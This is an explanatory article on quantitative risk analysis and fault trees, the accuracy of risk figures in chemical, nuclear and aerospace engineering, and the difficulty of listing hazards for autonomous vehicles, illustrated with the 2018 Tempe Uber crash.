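# The limits of quantitative risk analysis for autonomous safety-critical systems

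## What quantitative risk analysis does and why learned components strain it

Quantitative risk analysis estimates numerically how often a system will cause harm and how severe that harm will be. It is also called quantitative risk assessment (QRA) or probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Engineers usually model how failures combine, assign a probability to each, and compare the result with a level of risk that a regulator or the developer has accepted. The method developed through work on missiles, airliners and nuclear power stations. It is harder to apply to driverless vehicles, drones and mobile robots because they act without a human operator and rely on machine learning, and it is unclear how far to trust a calculated risk figure for them.

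Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to injury or death without anything else going wrong in the system. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014), a critique of quantitative risk analysis, uses a similar definition. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses "hazard" slightly more loosely, for any source of danger, and illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowing boat and small aboard a liner.

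Kaplan and Garrick also object to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. An accident that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years and an accident that kills one person every year both average one death a year, yet few people would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence. An analyst can use this list to draw a curve showing the probability that damage will reach or exceed each level.

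A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification, such as a program trained on many labelled camera images to pick out pedestrians. The operating domain is the places, weather, speeds and other conditions that the developers designed the system for. For a small bus, it might be a few streets at low speed in daylight. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A risk figure can be one item of that evidence. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues build their approach to autonomous systems around safety cases in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024).

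### The steps of an analysis

Quantitative risk analysis starts with a list of hazards. For a hypothetical driverless shuttle on public streets, the list might include failing to brake for a pedestrian, braking so hard that a standing passenger falls, and closing a door on someone's arm. The analyst then picks one undesired event and works backwards to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), warns that choosing too general an event makes the analysis unmanageable, while choosing too specific an event gives too narrow a view of the system.

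Next the analyst models how failures combine, most often with a fault tree, a diagram with the undesired event at the top and its possible causes branching out below, joined by logic gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, so backups appear as extra branches under AND gates. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a plant's on-site direct-current power, which fails only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the events below it occurs. For example, a valve that should be open may be shut because its hardware has failed, because someone shut it by mistake during maintenance, or because nobody reopened it after the last test.

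In the shuttle's tree, a collision with a pedestrian sits above an AND gate with three branches. A pedestrian must be in a position where the shuttle has to brake, which happens once per 1,000 miles. The learned detector must miss that pedestrian, which it does 1 time in 10,000. A backup brake must also fail, which it does 1 time in 100. A fuller tree would have an OR gate higher up for other routes to the same collision, such as a failure of the main brakes after a correct detection. Vesely and colleagues state that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst judges most credible, and that it is fundamentally a qualitative model, which the analyst may or may not quantify.

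Boeing's guide *Fault Tree for Safety*, which replaced a 1966 edition, recommends taking the numbers from the operating histories of similar systems with identical or similar parts. Its worked example uses US Air Force and Navy maintenance records and airline experience. When a system is too new to have a history, analysts use other sources. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, lists data on comparable parts used elsewhere (such as naval submarine reactors for the first nuclear power stations), tests, engineering models and expert opinion. She notes that test results are more useful the closer the tested part and its surroundings are to the real ones.

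There may be no relevant statistics for very rare events. Kaplan and Garrick therefore use "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of belief. They define the probability scale by comparison with a lottery, so that giving something a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. On this view, a shortage of data is a reason to use probability. As a result, two figures in the same tree can be based on very different amounts of experience.

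With the numbers in place, the analyst computes a total. Under an AND gate the probabilities multiply, provided that the events are independent, so that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another. Under an OR gate the exact rule for two events is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Analysts commonly drop the last term when the events are rare, which makes the answer slightly too high. For the shuttle the sum is short:

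10⁻³ braking situations per mile × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ collisions per mile

That is one pedestrian struck per billion miles. If the fleet drives 100 million miles a year, the expected number is 0.1 a year, or one collision every ten years on average.

Real trees are far larger. A tree with 100 gates typically has thousands of paths to the top event, according to Boeing, and one with 200 gates has millions. Boeing's engineers therefore estimated the total probability by simulating random failures. Because top events were so rare, the engineers made failures artificially frequent in the simulation, then weighted the results down to compensate. For an event with a probability of 0.00001, this cut the computing time from about 275 hours to 17 minutes.

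Multiplying separate probabilities in this way assumes that the failures are independent. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), so the shuttle's last factor should be the probability that the backup brake fails *given that the detector has just missed someone*. The figure of 1 in 100 is right only if the two failures are unrelated. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one condition makes two supposedly independent protections fail together. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves of similar design on parallel lines, with the same workload and environment, which are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates imply. Floods and earthquakes have the same effect on a larger scale. Paté-Cornell considers the systematic treatment of such dependencies a main advantage of the quantitative method over verbal judgements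 of risk.

The analyst then compares the total with an acceptance criterion, the level or test that the remaining risk must meet before the system may enter service. The best-known example comes from aviation. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. It assumes about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so it limits each one to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The match with the shuttle's 10⁻⁹ is a coincidence, because the shuttle's figure is per mile and amounts to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 20 miles per hour.

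The last step is to decide whether to reduce the risk further. In Boeing's worked example, the undesired event is the loss of steering during take-off. The first calculation gave 0.012 occurrences per 100,000 flight hours and showed which failures contributed most, including loose parts that could jam the rudder-pedal linkage. A protective cover over the linkage, a better locknut and a few other changes reduced the calculated rate to 0.0043. Boeing doubted that anyone would reduce the risk further in practice, and expected a cost-effectiveness study before any expensive improvement. British practice formally requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

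A design team can gain a lot from such an exercise even if the total is wrong, because the ranking of causes may still be right. Rae and colleagues found analysts using the method to compare designs, track risk over time and respond to public concern, as well as to check a figure against a target. They add that a numerical target is rarely the only basis for accepting a risk.

### Origins and standards

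People wanted such figures before they could produce them. In 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, the US plutonium works that General Electric ran for the government, proposed treating a reactor disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each one and combining the results. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that within eight months the company had concluded it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

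Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 for the Minuteman missile. Boeing adapted it to aircraft, and nuclear engineers began using it in the same decade. NASA tried it on the Apollo programme but dropped it because the estimated risk seemed too high. According to NASA (2018), the agency returned to quantitative risk assessment only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

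The first full-scale application was the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led and the NRC published in 1975. Wellock (2021) writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the study was received with such hostility that the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. Its reputation recovered after the Three Mile Island accident because it had identified safety weaknesses that led to the accident. The NRC now uses the method routinely, together with engineering judgement.

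Fault tree analysis has its own international standard, IEC 61025, and IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes it as a required technique in many safety frameworks, including those for aviation software and nuclear instrumentation. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires an assessment of the risk from each hazardous event. The assessment can be qualitative, but the standard also sets numerical limits on failure. At its strictest level, a safety function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles.

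The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes guidance on showing that dangerous failures in airliners are rare enough. The original 1982 version, *AC 25.1309-1*, presents structured analysis as supplementing, not replacing, the judgement of certification staff. A later revision, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on calculating the average probability of a failure per flight hour. By contrast, McDermid and colleagues characterise two newer standards, UL 4600 for autonomous products in general and ISO 21448 for road vehicles, as mostly setting goals, and note that such standards are not precise about how much evidence is enough.

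### What autonomous systems change

An automated system is easier to analyse when its surroundings are controlled. On London's Docklands Light Railway, physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the trains, and the railway has long run without drivers and has a good safety record. McDermid and colleagues contrast it with road vehicles and with factory robots that work beside people, which operate in surroundings that are complex, changing and only partly visible to them. For such systems, they think hazard identification, the first step of the analysis, is realistic only scenario by scenario, so the developer must show that the scenarios are sufficient. They also think it unrealistic to assume that a machine will always stay inside its operating domain, so a shuttle built for dry weather still needs a safe response to a sudden downpour.

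The goals of these machines are also only partly specified. A relay has clearly failed if it does not close when a voltage arrives. But a person told to "drive from York to London" uses general knowledge of the world to fill in thousands of unwritten details. When a machine takes over the task, its developers must settle those details in advance or leave them to training. To define the undesired event at the top of a fault tree, analysts need some agreement about what the system should have done, and that agreement may be missing for a shuttle edging past a stopped delivery van.

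Learning from data changes what a component's failure probability describes. A backup brake fails because something in it breaks or wears out, and maintenance records describe how similar brakes have failed before. A detector can miss a pedestrian without anything in it breaking. It runs the same program as it did a second earlier, and the miss results from the combination of its training and the particular scene. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of danger, in which a vehicle does harm although nothing in it is faulty. The shuttle's 1 in 10,000 is therefore a different sort of number from its 1 in 100, because it describes the detector together with a certain mix of people, clothing, light and weather. Even with a perfect detector, the shuttle could still make undesirable decisions. McDermid and colleagues analyse such decisions separately from errors in the machine's picture of its surroundings,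 and the shuttle's tree so far contains only an error in the picture.

Software also changes more often than valves do. Vesely and colleagues treat any system with an altered part as a new system that needs its own analysis, even when the change is an aircraft losing one of its four engines in flight. By that rule, developers would have to re-examine the tree every time they retrain the shuttle's detector. Retraining can change the detector's behaviour in scenes the developers did not mean to affect, so the old miss rate may not apply to the new version.

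Conventional analyses also often rely on a person to manage failures. In Boeing's steering example, several mechanical failures lead to a loss of control only if the pilot cannot hold the aircraft's heading, and the tree includes a probability for that. A tree for a driverless shuttle has no such branch, because there may be nobody on board to manage a loss of propulsion or communications, and handing control to a passenger may be impractical or unethical. However, McDermid and colleagues suggest that having a person supervise a partly automated car may carry more risk than full automation, because people find it hard to supervise a machine and to take over from it.

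## How accurate risk figures have been in conventional engineering

Engineers were calculating risk figures for valves, tanks and reactors decades before driverless vehicles appeared, but few people have checked how accurate those figures were. Rae and colleagues identified three claims that users make for quantitative risk analysis and searched for relevant empirical studies, but found very little direct evidence for or against any of the claims.

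The strongest claim for quantitative risk analysis is that the total risk figure is accurate enough to base decisions on, for example by comparing it with a target. Rae and colleagues judge this false. A weaker claim is that the analysis improves safety measurably more than similar work without numbers, even if the total is wrong. They consider this neither proved nor refuted, because nobody has tested it under controlled conditions. The weakest claim is that the analysis is of some use. They find this plausible, but add that being of some use would hardly justify such an elaborate and expensive technique.

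The closer a risk figure is to the target, the more accurate it must be. Suppose an aircraft system may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours, and the analyst calculates 0.8. If the true rate is more than 0.2 higher, the analysis will pass a system that should have failed. By contrast, when the NRC compared five American reactors in 1990 with a target of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year for the probability of an individual early death, it calculated 5 × 10⁻⁷ for two of them. Those two figures could have been up to ten times too low without changing the verdict.

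### Several teams, one plant

Researchers have checked whether different teams get similar risk figures for the same plant, because nobody can carry out the ideal test of building the same system many times, running every copy for 30 years and counting the accidents. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has coordinated several such comparisons at chemical sites. The first ran from 1988 to 1990 with 11 teams. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) write in *ASSURANCE* that the results differed greatly, but that the organisers could not examine the reasons in enough detail.

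The JRC and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory ran a second exercise from 1998 to 2001 to find those reasons. The seven teams included Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the Dutch research organisation TNO and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. They analysed an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser plant. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and road tankers. All the teams received the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff. Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh counted how many independent events would have to coincide to cause it.

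*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that some of the frequencies calculated by different teams differed by more than a factor of 10,000. One team expected the connection between a road tanker and its unloading arm to fail about once in 270 years, and another about once in 6.7 million years. The teams also calculated how far away the gas would still be concentrated enough to kill 1 person in 100 if a ship's tank ruptured and spilled ammonia onto water in unfavourable weather. Their answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

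Differences of this size can change planning decisions. For a burst pressurised tank, a planner would have drawn a danger zone of 570 metres using one team's result and 3,800 metres using another's. The teams also estimated how many people a single accident could affect at a frequency of once in 100,000 years, and their answers ranged from 20 to 2,000. All the estimates were over the Dutch limit of 10, so the teams would have reached the same verdict. However, the organisers had deliberately placed more people near the site than lived around the real one, and the verdict might have been less clear at a safer location.

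Much of the disagreement came from choices the analysts made before calculating anything. For one feed pipe, one team counted failures along 10 metres of pipe and others along nearly a kilometre. Some teams took different failure rates from the same data source. The teams also disagreed about what a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank was. Some assumed that all the contents escaped into the air at once, others that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one that part of the roof gave way.

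The organisers then gave every team the same pipe lengths, operating hours and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. For seven of the eleven accidents, the highest frequency was now less than 100 times the lowest. For the road tanker's unloading arm, it was still 14,000 times the lowest. One team had included accidental truck movement and badly connected flanges, for which there were no general failure data, and its answer depended mostly on its guesses about these. For the bursting of a road tanker, the ratio of highest to lowest grew from about 150 to about 3,000.

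The teams agreed more on how accidents ranked by likelihood than on how likely each one was. All six teams that calculated frequencies ranked the bursting of a road tanker among the least likely accidents, and four of them ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. The team that had only counted coinciding events ranked the bursting tanker among the most likely because, according to Lauridsen and colleagues, its method ignored how strong each protection was. This is some evidence that quantifying failures helps to rank them, even when the numbers are unreliable.

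A third exercise examined whether experts would agree about an existing risk analysis. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes how ten reviewers, many of them from national regulators, assessed a study of a Hungarian maize-processing plant that stored sulphur dioxide and ethanol. The reviewers could change the accident frequencies and choose between models of how heat, blast and toxic gas injure people. The JRC put each reviewer's changes into the same software, and the resulting risk figures differed considerably. The reviewers' opinions varied no less than in the earlier exercises. They debated the failure data and injury models at length but paid little attention to the assumption that staff would react to a leak within 20 minutes, although the result was very sensitive to it.

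Across the European exercises, Rae and colleagues report that estimates of the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release differed by up to six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, and that differences of more than three orders were common. In the ammonia exercise, estimated frequencies of individual equipment failures differed by about four orders at most.

### Why disagreement limits accuracy

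If two estimates differ by a factor of a million, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. Nobody can tell which from the figures alone, and a company that commissions only one analysis will not see the disagreement. Estimates that agree may still be inaccurate, because teams that rely on the same failure database can share its errors.

Analysts often give error ranges with their figures, but these ranges may be too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread of estimates across the teams.

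One could reply that a probability only expresses a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick hold, so two teams can honestly give different figures for the same tank. Rae and colleagues accept that an analysis can be scientifically valid in this sense if it describes the assessor's uncertainty well. But when a regulator compares the figure with a fixed limit, the decision may depend on which team did the analysis.

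The benchmark exercises also have limits as evidence. They cover chemical sites, and Rae and colleagues know of no research comparing how well analysts do in different industries. Lauridsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the spread came from how they set up the ammonia exercise, with one site visit and little involvement of plant staff. A company's own analysts could avoid some of the resulting misunderstandings. Still, Rae and colleagues found no study that contradicted the benchmark results.

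Consequence models are easier to check than accident frequencies, because researchers can release gas on purpose and measure where it goes. HSE (2022) compared many models' predictions with measurements from ammonia releases. Some predictions agreed well, but overall the predicted concentrations ranged over one to two orders of magnitude.

### Predictions and outcomes

The accident record is a poor test of predictions about very rare events. Rae and colleagues give the example of a plant that runs for 40 years without an accident after an analysis has predicted one every million years. If the prediction is right, the chance of such a clean record is about 99.996%. If the true rate is one every thousand years, the chance is still about 96%, so the clean record is almost no help in telling which rate is correct. An accident would be much stronger evidence against the prediction, because the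 chance of one in those 40 years would be only 1 in 25,000 if the prediction were right.

More frequent events, such as failures of individual parts, allow better comparisons between predictions and outcomes. The NRC has published studies of how reliable particular reactor systems have been in service. However, the NRC uses those results in its larger risk calculations, so Rae and colleagues do not count them as independent evidence that the overall figures are accurate. Paté-Cornell recommends also using near misses and other early signs of trouble, which can provide information before an accident happens.

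The Space Shuttle had enough flights and losses for a rough comparison of estimated and actual risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Near the end of the programme, the agency recalculated the risk of the earliest flights as roughly 1 in 10.

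The managers' figure was far too low, but it is little evidence of how accurate quantitative risk analysis is, because NASA had not yet returned to the method after dropping it during Apollo. Those who recalculated the risk had the benefit of knowing how the two shuttles had been lost. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed NASA's risk assessment after Challenger and, according to Rae and colleagues, criticized obviously unrealistic results, results that seemed contrived to meet a target, and a lack of peer review.

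Other comparisons suggest that analysts often leave out the cause of the eventual accident. Rae and colleagues cite the engineer J. Crawford, who looked at the few cases where safety estimates could be compared with accidents and found that the accidents came from causes the analysts had not quantified. They also cite Suokas and Pyy, who compared hazard analyses for several chemical plants with the plants' later accident and incident records. The analysts had missed a significant number of hazards, doing best on physical failures and worst on management and design problems.

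The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident shows how much an assumption about a plant's surroundings can matter. The plant's designers had allowed for a 5.7-metre tsunami. Modelling had suggested that a 15.7-metre tsunami was credible, and the one that caused the accident was 14 metres. More accurate failure rates for the plant's pumps and valves would not have corrected the designers' assumption.

### Grading an analysis

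Defenders of quantitative risk analysis often blame its failures on poor or misused analyses. Rae and colleagues reply that this defence works only if reviewers can tell a good analysis from a bad one, and they propose a five-level maturity model to help reviewers do so. An analysis reaches a given level only if it is free of the flaws that belong to the levels below.

| Level | Condition of the analysis | Examples of flaws |
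|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Reviewers cannot reconstruct what the analysts did | No description of the system boundary; missing source material; unclear methods |
| 2. Invalid | Errors in the analysis greatly outweigh the uncertainty it is meant to measure | No account of software or human error; failure to use available data; a result that exactly meets the target |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Errors are about as large as that uncertainty | False assumptions of independence; careless use of expert opinion |
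| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent experts can still disagree because the data or the science are insufficient | Disputed extrapolation from data; a suspected cause of failure with no evidence for or against it |
| Ω. Ideal | No systematic uncertainty remains | None, but no real analysis can reach this level |

Flaws at the lowest levels are the most serious. A Level 1 analysis may also contain errors from higher levels, but reviewers cannot recognise them until the analysts supply the missing records. Rae and colleagues consider such an analysis unsafe for anyone to use. By contrast, a competent engineer may be able to use a flawed but well-documented analysis for some purposes by allowing for its flaws.

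In their experience, the most common flaw in probability calculations is the wrong treatment of dependencies between events. Their most extreme example is a mechanical containment system with a calculated probability of failure of 10⁻⁷² each time it was needed. The analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. That is equivalent to giving each bolt a one-in-a-million chance of failure and multiplying the twelve chances together. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 failures of a bolt came from a shared cause, such as a bad batch of steel, which broke all twelve. The probability of losing containment would then be at least:

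10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸

This is 64 orders of magnitude higher than the original answer. Even if the shared cause were a thousand times rarer, it would still account for nearly all of the risk.

Rae and colleagues checked their list of flaws against nine published peer reviews, including one of WASH-1400, the Reactor Safety Study. All but two of the flaws appeared in at least one review, and Rae and colleagues had seen the other two in their own work. This suggests that the flaws are real. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because they added to it whenever a source described an error it did not cover. No one has shown that analyses at higher levels of the model produce more accurate totals, and Rae and colleagues call the model a hypothesis that still needs evaluation.

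### The value of the analysis without the total

George Apostolakis, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, responded to press criticism of quantitative risk assessment in a 2004 article. In the working-paper version, *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003), he argues that the method complements traditional safety methods. He wants decisions to be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", meaning that engineers should use what they learn from the analysis together with traditional safety requirements, rather than decide on the calculated figure alone.

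According to Rae and colleagues, Apostolakis deliberately did not defend the calculation of total risk. He argued instead that numbers are needed because they let engineers rank accident scenarios and deal with the most important ones first, help the people involved communicate, and bring together information from different disciplines. They also expose uncertainty, because an analyst who has to enter a failure rate for a part may discover that nobody has good data on it.

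The benchmark exercises give this defence some support. In the ammonia exercise, the teams' rankings agreed better than their frequencies did. Fabbri and colleagues concluded that the absolute figure is not necessarily the most important outcome, because the work improves understanding of the plant and its critical parts. On this view, even widely differing analyses of one system could all be useful. Rae and colleagues suggest that commissioning several analyses from people with different backgrounds might be a cost-effective way to learn about a system's dangers.

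The benefits that practitioners report from quantitative risk analysis might come from spending a long time studying the system rather than from the numbers themselves. To test this, researchers could have some teams analyse a system with numbers and others without, then count how many distinct chains of events leading to an accident each team found. Nobody has run such a comparison. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) examined what evidence supports the claims people make for the method and reviewed ways of validating individual analyses.

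Apostolakis considers peer review essential to the process, but it may not be dependable. The reviewers of the Hungarian plant disagreed with one another about as much as separate teams of analysts had in earlier exercises, and Rae and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how well expert review catches errors. Apostolakis also saw an advantage in some analyses leaving software out. He did not think valid models of software failure existed, but an analyst can hardly leave software out when assessing a machine that software controls.

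Rae and colleagues believe that quantitative risk analysis, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, and they regard assessing the absolute size of a risk as a necessary part of good safety regulation. They advise being sceptical of any particular result and using the analysis mainly to find ways of managing risk. They do not recommend replacing it with qualitative assessment, because many of the same flaws affect that too. For example, an analyst using either method can overlook a hazard or wrongly assume that two protections are independent.

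## Listing hazards in an open environment

A risk total covers only the hazards that somebody listed. If nobody working on a driverless shuttle thinks of its door closing on someone's arm, that accident adds nothing to the total, as if its probability were zero. The European Union's AI Act also starts from a list, since it requires developers of high-risk systems to identify "known and foreseeable" risks, as Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) explain in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*.

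### Methods of finding hazards

The guide-word study, or hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry. A team of specialists divides the system into elements and combines the attributes of each element, such as flow, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". Each combination describes a possible deviation from what the designers intended. If the deviation could be dangerous, the team records its causes and ways to prevent it or limit the harm.

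In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) applied the method to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a learned detector to find its dock. By combining "no" with "action" on the link between camera and detector, they identified that the vehicle could follow an erratic path if the current disturbed it and it did nothing to correct its course. One possible cause was a loss of camera data. Their remedies included a backup acoustic guidance system and keeping the greatest safe distance from obstacles when in doubt.

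HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the design. But a detector trained on too few pictures of people with bicycles may miss such people while working exactly as designed. Qi and colleagues therefore extended the study to the training process and the internal layers of the network. The guide word "less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, then means too little data. The team has more places to look but must still imagine what could go wrong in each.

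Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction to a fault tree. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects on the whole system. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) consider both methods insufficient for highly automated driving, because harm can also come from interactions between working parts, or between the vehicle and its surroundings.

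Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst draws the control loops, including the source of each command and the feedback it receives, then looks for circumstances in which it would be dangerous to give a command, omit it, mistime it or apply it for the wrong duration. For example, an autonomous shuttle's command to keep going can be dangerous even when every part works, if the software represents the road incorrectly. The method still depends on the analyst to think of such circumstances.

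Developers of automated vehicles also collect scenarios, which are descriptions of traffic situations, from accident records, everyday driving and expert knowledge. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) describe European projects that let users search several scenario databases together. They call the number of possible scenarios virtually infinite and think organisations can cover the rare ones only by collaborating.

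### Why the list is hard to complete

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) illustrates how quickly the number of possible situations grows as more features of a scene are considered. The study divided 1,104 hours of simulated driving into 113,767 segments and classified each by its scene's features. With only some of the features, the segments fell into 175 classes. With all of them, 3,702 possible classes never appeared. These were too many to examine one by one, so the researchers looked for pairs of features that had never occurred together.

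Many situations in an open environment may be harmless, but developers cannot find the dangerous ones by looking for broken parts. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for harm that occurs without a system fault, uses "triggering condition" for circumstances that expose a weakness in the system, such as glare that blinds a camera. Developers are supposed to find these conditions, deal with them and argue that few dangerous ones remain unknown. Burton and McDermid think that some will inevitably remain, especially complicated combinations of conditions inside and outside the vehicle.

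The vehicle's decisions also change which situations it encounters. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fault that limits a car's braking to 4 m/s². In an ordinary car this is a hazard, because the driver expects to brake harder. An automated car that has detected the fault can slow down and leave larger gaps. Even without a fault, an automated car programmed to avoid uncomfortable braking (above 3 m/s²) should rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s².

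An analyst cannot take the frequency of emergencies directly from records of human driving, because it depends partly on the design being assessed. The shuttle's rate of one braking situation per 1,000 miles would fall if the shuttle slowed down near parked vans and rise if it did not.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was under computer control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that contributed to the crash, and the driving software had reported no sensor or system failure. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

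| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
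| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Instead, it predicted her path from how objects of each class usually move, and it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. The design did not account for jaywalking. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian.

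The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second, so that it would not react violently to false alarms, while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. It was also designed not to brake at full force if doing so could only soften a collision, not prevent it. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

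An analyst could have listed every sensor fault in this car and still failed to foresee the accident. A team using guide words might have found the danger by asking what would happen if an object's classification kept changing. An analyst examining the control loops might have noticed that the operator was supposed to take over during a one-second pause, with no alert that the pause had begun.

But jaywalking was foreseeable. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally encountering jaywalkers, and their training covered such encounters. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. The crash is therefore better evidence that a design can fail to account for known hazards than that hazards are impossible to foresee.

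After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for jaywalking and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also stopped switching off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of how the woman moved.

### Gaps between the imagined, recorded and real worlds

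McDermid, Jia and Habli (2019), in *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the world as designers imagine it, the world as sensors record it, and the real world. Hazards can go unnoticed where the three differ. In the Tempe crash, a woman was walking a bicycle across the road. The designers had imagined pedestrians crossing at crosswalks, and the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

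When the world analysts imagine differs from the real one, they omit hazards or make false assumptions, as the designers of the Fukushima plant did about tsunamis. They may also overlook common-cause failures.

Differences between the recorded and real worlds are harder to notice because they affect the evidence itself. If the shuttle's developers count pedestrians from its detector's output, the count will leave out everyone the detector missed, and more driving will not correct it. The imagined world can also differ from the recorded one because nobody used the available data. Under the maturity model of Rae and colleagues, this flaw is serious enough to invalidate an analysis. For example, Uber's operators had encountered jaywalkers, but the design did not reflect their experience.

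Burton and McDermid describe a related "semantic gap" between what people want from a system and what its specification states. They attribute it partly to machines taking over decisions from people without having a person's understanding of the context. These accounts help reviewers look for missing hazards, but not estimate how many there are.

### Estimating what is missing

ISO 21448 requires developers to show, with sufficient confidence, that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes. Nobody can count unknown scenarios directly, but developers can measure how often new types of situation still appear in testing. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

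probability that the next situation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ situations observed

Suppose the shuttle's developers record 10,000 encounters with pedestrians and sort them into types, 30 of which appear only once. The estimated probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet with 500 encounters a day would average one or two a day of a type that never appeared in testing.

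Each of the 30 one-off encounters is the only one of its type in the record, so it would have been of a new type if it had come last. The share of such encounters in the record is therefore an estimate of how often the next encounter will be of a new type.

The estimate assumes that future situations will come from the same source and occur with the same frequencies as those in the record. If the developers tested in summer, 0.3% may be far too low for a snowy January. Engineers call this difference between testing and use "distribution shift". *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) shows how to correct for it, but testers must know how much more or less often each kind of task will occur in use than in testing.

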